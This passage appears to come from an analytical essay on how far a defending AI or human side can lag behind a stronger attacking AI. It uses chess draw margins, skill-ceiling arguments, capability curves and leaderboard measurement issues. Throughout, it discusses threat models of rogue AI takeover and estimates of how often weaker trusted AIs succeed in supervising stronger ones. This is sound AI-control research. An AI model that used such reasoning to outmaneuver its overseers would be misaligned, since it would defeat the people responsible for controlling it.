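An attacker can often pick the time and place, so unbalanced openings may be a better comparison than balanced ones. Stockfish 14 lost 85% of the game pairs played from unbalanced openings, even though it had the favoured side in one game of each pair. A defender might never get the favoured side against an attacker who always picks the time and place.

The Rao-Kupper formula can show how this affects the lag that a defender can tolerate. If p is the highest acceptable chance that the attacker wins one contest, m is the drawing margin and b is the attacker's head start, then the largest tolerable gap is

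d = m − b − 400 × log₁₀((1 − p)/p)

For a margin of 800 points, which is realistic for top engines, the formula gives these gaps. A negative gap means the defender has to be stronger.

| Acceptable chance of losing one contest | Defender has a 400-point head start | Level start | Attacker has a 400-point head start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| 10% | 818 | 418 | 18 |
| 1% | 402 | 2 | −398 |
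| 0.1% | 0 | −400 | −800 |

If both sides start level, a defender that can accept a 10% risk of losing a contest can trail the attacker by more than 400 points. A defender that can accept only a 1% risk must be almost as strong as the attacker, because even two equal players each win about 1% of their games at this margin. To have a 90% chance of surviving 100 contests, a defender must keep its risk to about 0.1% per contest, which would require it to be 400 points stronger than the attacker or to start with an equivalent advantage.

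The formula fits engine games only roughly, and nobody knows the margin or the head start in a contest between AI systems. The trade-offs between these quantities still apply to such contests. A wide drawing margin can make up for a large lag, but a demanding safety target or a badly chosen field can use up the whole margin.

The starting position may also favour the defender. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes a rogue AI that people catch early, while it still depends on them for electricity and servers and has the world's armed forces against it. This would give the defender a very large head start. Some readers replied that a clever AI would avoid fighting from such a position if it could.

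KataGo's training provides some evidence on steering. Its main developer explained in the comments on the same essay that in some self-play games one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides have this information. The side with more search learns to prefer positions where its opponent is more likely to make a mistake. The other side learns to prefer simpler positions, where searching less does little harm. A weaker player can therefore also steer the game toward positions that suit it, as long as it has information about the gap.

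### Does the real world have a ceiling?

These calculations use a drawing margin from chess. In Go the margin is zero, so draws would not help a lagging defender. Whether the draw argument offers such a defender any hope depends on whether the real world is more like chess or Go, and on whether skill ever stops mattering there.

#### The case that it does

Noughts and crosses has a low skill ceiling and chess seems to have a much higher one, so perhaps larger contests have one too.

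The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* uses AlphaZero to argue that vast superiority may look less strange than people expect. It predicts that if all the world's grandmasters worked together on one move a day, AlphaZero would still win 100 games before they won one. Yet AlphaZero's play mostly agreed with existing human theory. On this view, a much stronger player may mainly make fewer mistakes, and a defender could already know most of what matters. But the grandmasters know this theory too, and the post still expects them to lose this badly.

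A commenter on the chess essay made a better argument from uncertainty, suggesting that when the results of actions are very hard to predict, intelligence helps only on average over a long time and might not decide a single contest, even one for world domination. Someone much smarter than a meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather on a particular day next year more accurately. It might even take fewer resources to control the planet's weather than to predict it that far ahead. The commenter added that only plans with a generous margin for error are practical, which limits the advantage of an exceptionally precise plan.

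In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that the value of skill in forecasting depends on how far ahead one looks. When the future is nearly certain, a simple rule predicts it as well as a complicated model does. At medium range, skill and data help a great deal. Beyond some point, many systems are so chaotic that even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman conclude that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy, and that an AI would have a much smaller advantage over humans in running a company than in engineering.

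Barak and Edelman cite the army test scores of Swedish men as evidence. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors averaged about 1.2. If the ability to process information decided who succeeds as a leader, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. This is weak evidence about AI, because the differences between people are small compared with the gap people worry about between humans and a superintelligence, and because companies also choose their leaders for many other reasons.

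Barak and Edelman's argument about unpredictability is stronger than the Swedish data, but it covers only part of the problem. They expect AI to surpass people in hacking, which they count as a short-term skill. An attack made of short steps with quick results would fall in the range where they expect intelligence to help most. They answer that the defenders would have short-term AI too, and could use it to produce much more software that is mathematically proven secure. They see the relevant contest as one between an AI with long-term plans and people using powerful AI tools that have no such plans. One reader objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists.

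#### How much can intelligence speed up a search?

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, derives a limit on a different advantage, the speed at which a more intelligent agent makes discoveries. In this model, an agent has a pool of ideas to test, and a fraction r of them would be useful. With probability β, the agent's intelligence, it picks the best idea. Otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking something useful is therefore

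β + (1 − β) × r

Every test takes the same time however clever the agent is, so the ratio of two agents' chances is also the ratio of their speeds. If the agents have intelligence levels of 0.9 and 0.1, the cleverer one is 1.7 times as fast when half of the ideas are useful and 4.8 times as fast when a tenth are. As useful ideas become rarer, the speed ratio approaches but never exceeds the ratio of the two intelligence levels, which is 9.

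The bound is a mathematical fact about the model, and it gives a defender limited reassurance. Luuk notes that the model leaves out competitive races. If each side needed one discovery, and the attacker made discoveries at random moments but nine times as often as the defender, the attacker would make its discovery first 90% of the time. The ratio can also be far larger than 9 if the defender's level is low enough.

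#### The case that it doesn't

Other commenters on the chess essay thought the real world is so much larger than chess that nobody is near the ceiling on skill, and that even a small advantage could decide the outcome. One compared humans dealing with real life to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets half the rules.

The comparison with the four-year-old supports the possibility of very large skill gaps, but not the idea that small ones are decisive. In chess and Go, a small edge matters least among weak players, because both sides make large mistakes. One rank in Go makes far less difference between beginners than between professionals. If humans and today's AI systems are all beginners at real life, a defender slightly behind the attacker might still do quite well, but one far behind would not be protected by any limit on how much the attacker's extra skill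 could help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, argues against a nearby ceiling on ability in a parable called *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town club player, believes he has reached the top tier of chess, where players differ only in style. He loses to a visiting international master who is also playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman attributes the loss to luck and faster play because he can't imagine a better move than his own. He later uses the same reasoning to argue that nothing could be much more intelligent than a human. His opponent in that argument replies that this reasoning would make humans no more intelligent than squirrels.

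The parable is right that people at any level can easily mistake the limit of what they understand for the limit of what is possible. In real chess, Stockfish 14 was the best engine of 2021 but was far behind three years later. But the parable doesn't show that extra intelligence always wins contests. The international master in the story remarks that the possibilities of chess are "not as wide as the Earth", and that one player can be simply better than another in that smaller universe. In a contest with more possibilities, the weaker side might have more ways to be useful or to escape.

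Researchers who disagree about the effects of AI also disagree about how many tasks resemble chess. In a set of slides for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human performance. Chess players face computational limits, which machines can overcome. Writers face limits inherent in the task, and medical researchers are limited by a lack of knowledge. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess, so superintelligence would add less to them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses the history of chess to suggest that such arguments may later look badly wrong. It also argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will.

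However, an attacker may not need to be superhuman at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* says an AI could probably take over the world even if humans still beat it at one well-known set of puzzles. A ceiling on performance in some tasks would protect a defender only if an attacker had to rely on those tasks.

#### The case that chess can't tell us

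Some readers of the chess essay rejected the whole comparison. In chess the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and neither can find new pieces. In real life, someone with fewer resources can make alliances, deceive people, hide, or secretly gather more. One critic therefore thought that the handicap an amateur needs against Stockfish is basically no evidence of what people would need against an AI. Another reader defended the experiment as evidence that took little effort to get, and said they would have changed their mind somewhat if Stockfish had won despite an overwhelming handicap.

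Real conflicts differ from chess in ways that don't all favour the attacker. A government can sometimes change the rules after falling behind, which a chess player can't do. One commenter argued that human institutions are badly designed and easy to bring down, citing Operation Bernhard, Germany's Second World War plan to forge British banknotes. Another replied that Britain could have used tax and bank records to restore people's savings and then issued a more secure note.

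These critics are right that board-game results can't supply a number for the real world, but the results can still refute general claims. Chess is a counterexample to the claim that the more skilled side must always win, because engines survive large skill gaps by drawing. It also refutes the claim that skilled players are safe once they can draw, since three years of development were enough to break down Stockfish 14's defence in more than a third of the pairs.

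### A curve with two flat parts

Both sides of the argument about ceilings could be right about different tasks, or about the same task at different levels of ability. Engels and colleagues express this as a curve. They give each AI a general rating for its overall capability and a separate rating for its skill at one task, and propose that the two are related in three stages:

- Below a general rating of g₁, the AI can't do the task, and small improvements don't help. The average toddler never wins at chess.
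- Between g₁ and g₂, skill at the task rises in a straight line. Each extra point of general capability adds α points of skill.
- Above g₂, the AI already does the task as well as possible, so further capability adds nothing.

In the middle part of the curve, the skill rating is

skill = lowest skill + α × (general rating − g₁)

Suppose that g₁ is 1000, g₂ is 1600 and α is 1.5, that both sides have the same curve, and that the attacker is always 400 general points ahead.

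| Defender's general rating | Attacker's general rating | Gap in task skill | Attacker's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 1000 | 0 | 50% |
| 1200 | 1600 | 600 | 97% |
| 1500 | 1900 | 150 | 70% |
| 1600 | 2000 | 0 | 50% |

The same general lag can therefore be nearly fatal or make no difference, depending on where the defender is on the curve. Any figure for a tolerable lag applies only to a specific task and specific levels of capability on both sides, so these have to be stated with it.

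Engels and colleagues tested the curve on a game called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then adding five minus whatever the opponent just added, which brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. The researchers explained the rules to a range of language models, had each write a program to play the game, and ran the programs against each other. They measured the models' general capability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

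The results followed the predicted curve. The weakest models wrote about equally bad programs, better models wrote steadily better ones, and the improvement stopped once models had found the winning method. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve well, possibly because Chatbot Arena's ratings partly measure what people like.

Performance at Counting-to-21 was bound to level off once the models solved the game, so the test doesn't show that performance levels off in open-ended tasks. But the game is an example of a ceiling without draws, because the program that starts always wins when both play perfectly. If attack and defence have different curves, as Engels and colleagues allow, both sides could reach their limits with the attacker's limit still higher. The defender would then keep losing however much more capable it became.

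Most tasks of practical interest have no known perfect method. Engels and colleagues studied four more complex games about supervising AI. Assuming no ceiling on skill, they estimated that trusted AIs would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time against an AI 400 Elo points stronger.

### Measuring the lag between AI systems

Judging whether a defending AI is too far behind requires measuring the gap, and comparisons of AI models have much the same problems as chess ratings.

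On Chatbot Arena and similar leaderboards, a user sends a request to two anonymous models, reads both answers, and picks the better one or calls a draw. The leaderboard then calculates ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. *JudgeArena* (2026), a system that uses language models as judges, calculates ratings the same way and reports them on the 400-point scale used in chess.

The judge can change the result. *JudgeArena* compares ratings from human votes with ratings from a language model's verdicts on 2,000 contests between 20 models. With its default judge, a model's two ratings differ by 54 points on average. An error of that size can make one of two equal models look like a 58% favourite, so a 50-point lag in ratings from a language model's verdicts may reflect judging error rather than a difference in skill.

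Draws are as common in comparisons between AI models as in much human chess. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 160,000 contests from three collections and found that 30–40% were draws. The usual rating formulas treat a draw as evidence that the two models are about equally good, and move their ratings closer together.

Tang and colleagues suspected that draws depend more on the request than on the models. They recalculated the ratings without updating after draws, using four rating systems on each of the three collections. Skipping those updates improved predictions of later results, including draws, in 11 of the 12 cases, typically by about 1% in relative terms. Draws were also about as common between models with moderately different ratings as between models with nearly equal ones. They were slightly rarer only among the most mismatched tenth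 of pairings.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 requests for difficulty. A draw was 37% more likely on the easiest requests. Both models can usually handle these, so their answers don't show which model is better. Two strong engines likewise tend to draw from a balanced opening, and harder requests can help separate models as unbalanced openings help separate engines. The analogy is inexact because they found no clear relation between difficulty and draws above the easiest level.

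#### Tests near full marks

The problem is worse on tests with a fixed list of questions, because no model can score above 100%. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and model A answers 485 correctly and model B answers 490. B's lead is one percentage point, about as large as the difference that chance alone would typically produce. A much stronger third model could score at most two points higher than B, even if it could solve problems that neither A nor B could begin.

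As with game pairs, it helps to leave out the ties. If B alone is right on 8 questions and A alone on 3, only those 11 questions separate the models. If the models were equally good, B would do at least this well about one time in nine, so this result isn't enough to tell which model is better. Adding more questions can help, but using harder ones usually helps more, for the same reason that Noomen chooses openings in which one side is close to winning.

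Measuring a lag in months can avoid the upper limit on scores. The lag is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, and testers can work it out from the dates on which each reached the same score. By this measure, someone using Stockfish 18 when version 19 came out in September 2026 was about seven months behind.

Measuring the gap in months also becomes misleading when both systems score near the maximum on a test. Suppose the leader reached 90% in January and the follower reached 90% in July. The follower was six months behind on questions of that difficulty. By December both may score 98%, and the test can no longer show whether the leader has improved little since January or moved much further ahead on harder problems. A defender could then appear to have caught up only because the test no longer measures the difference.
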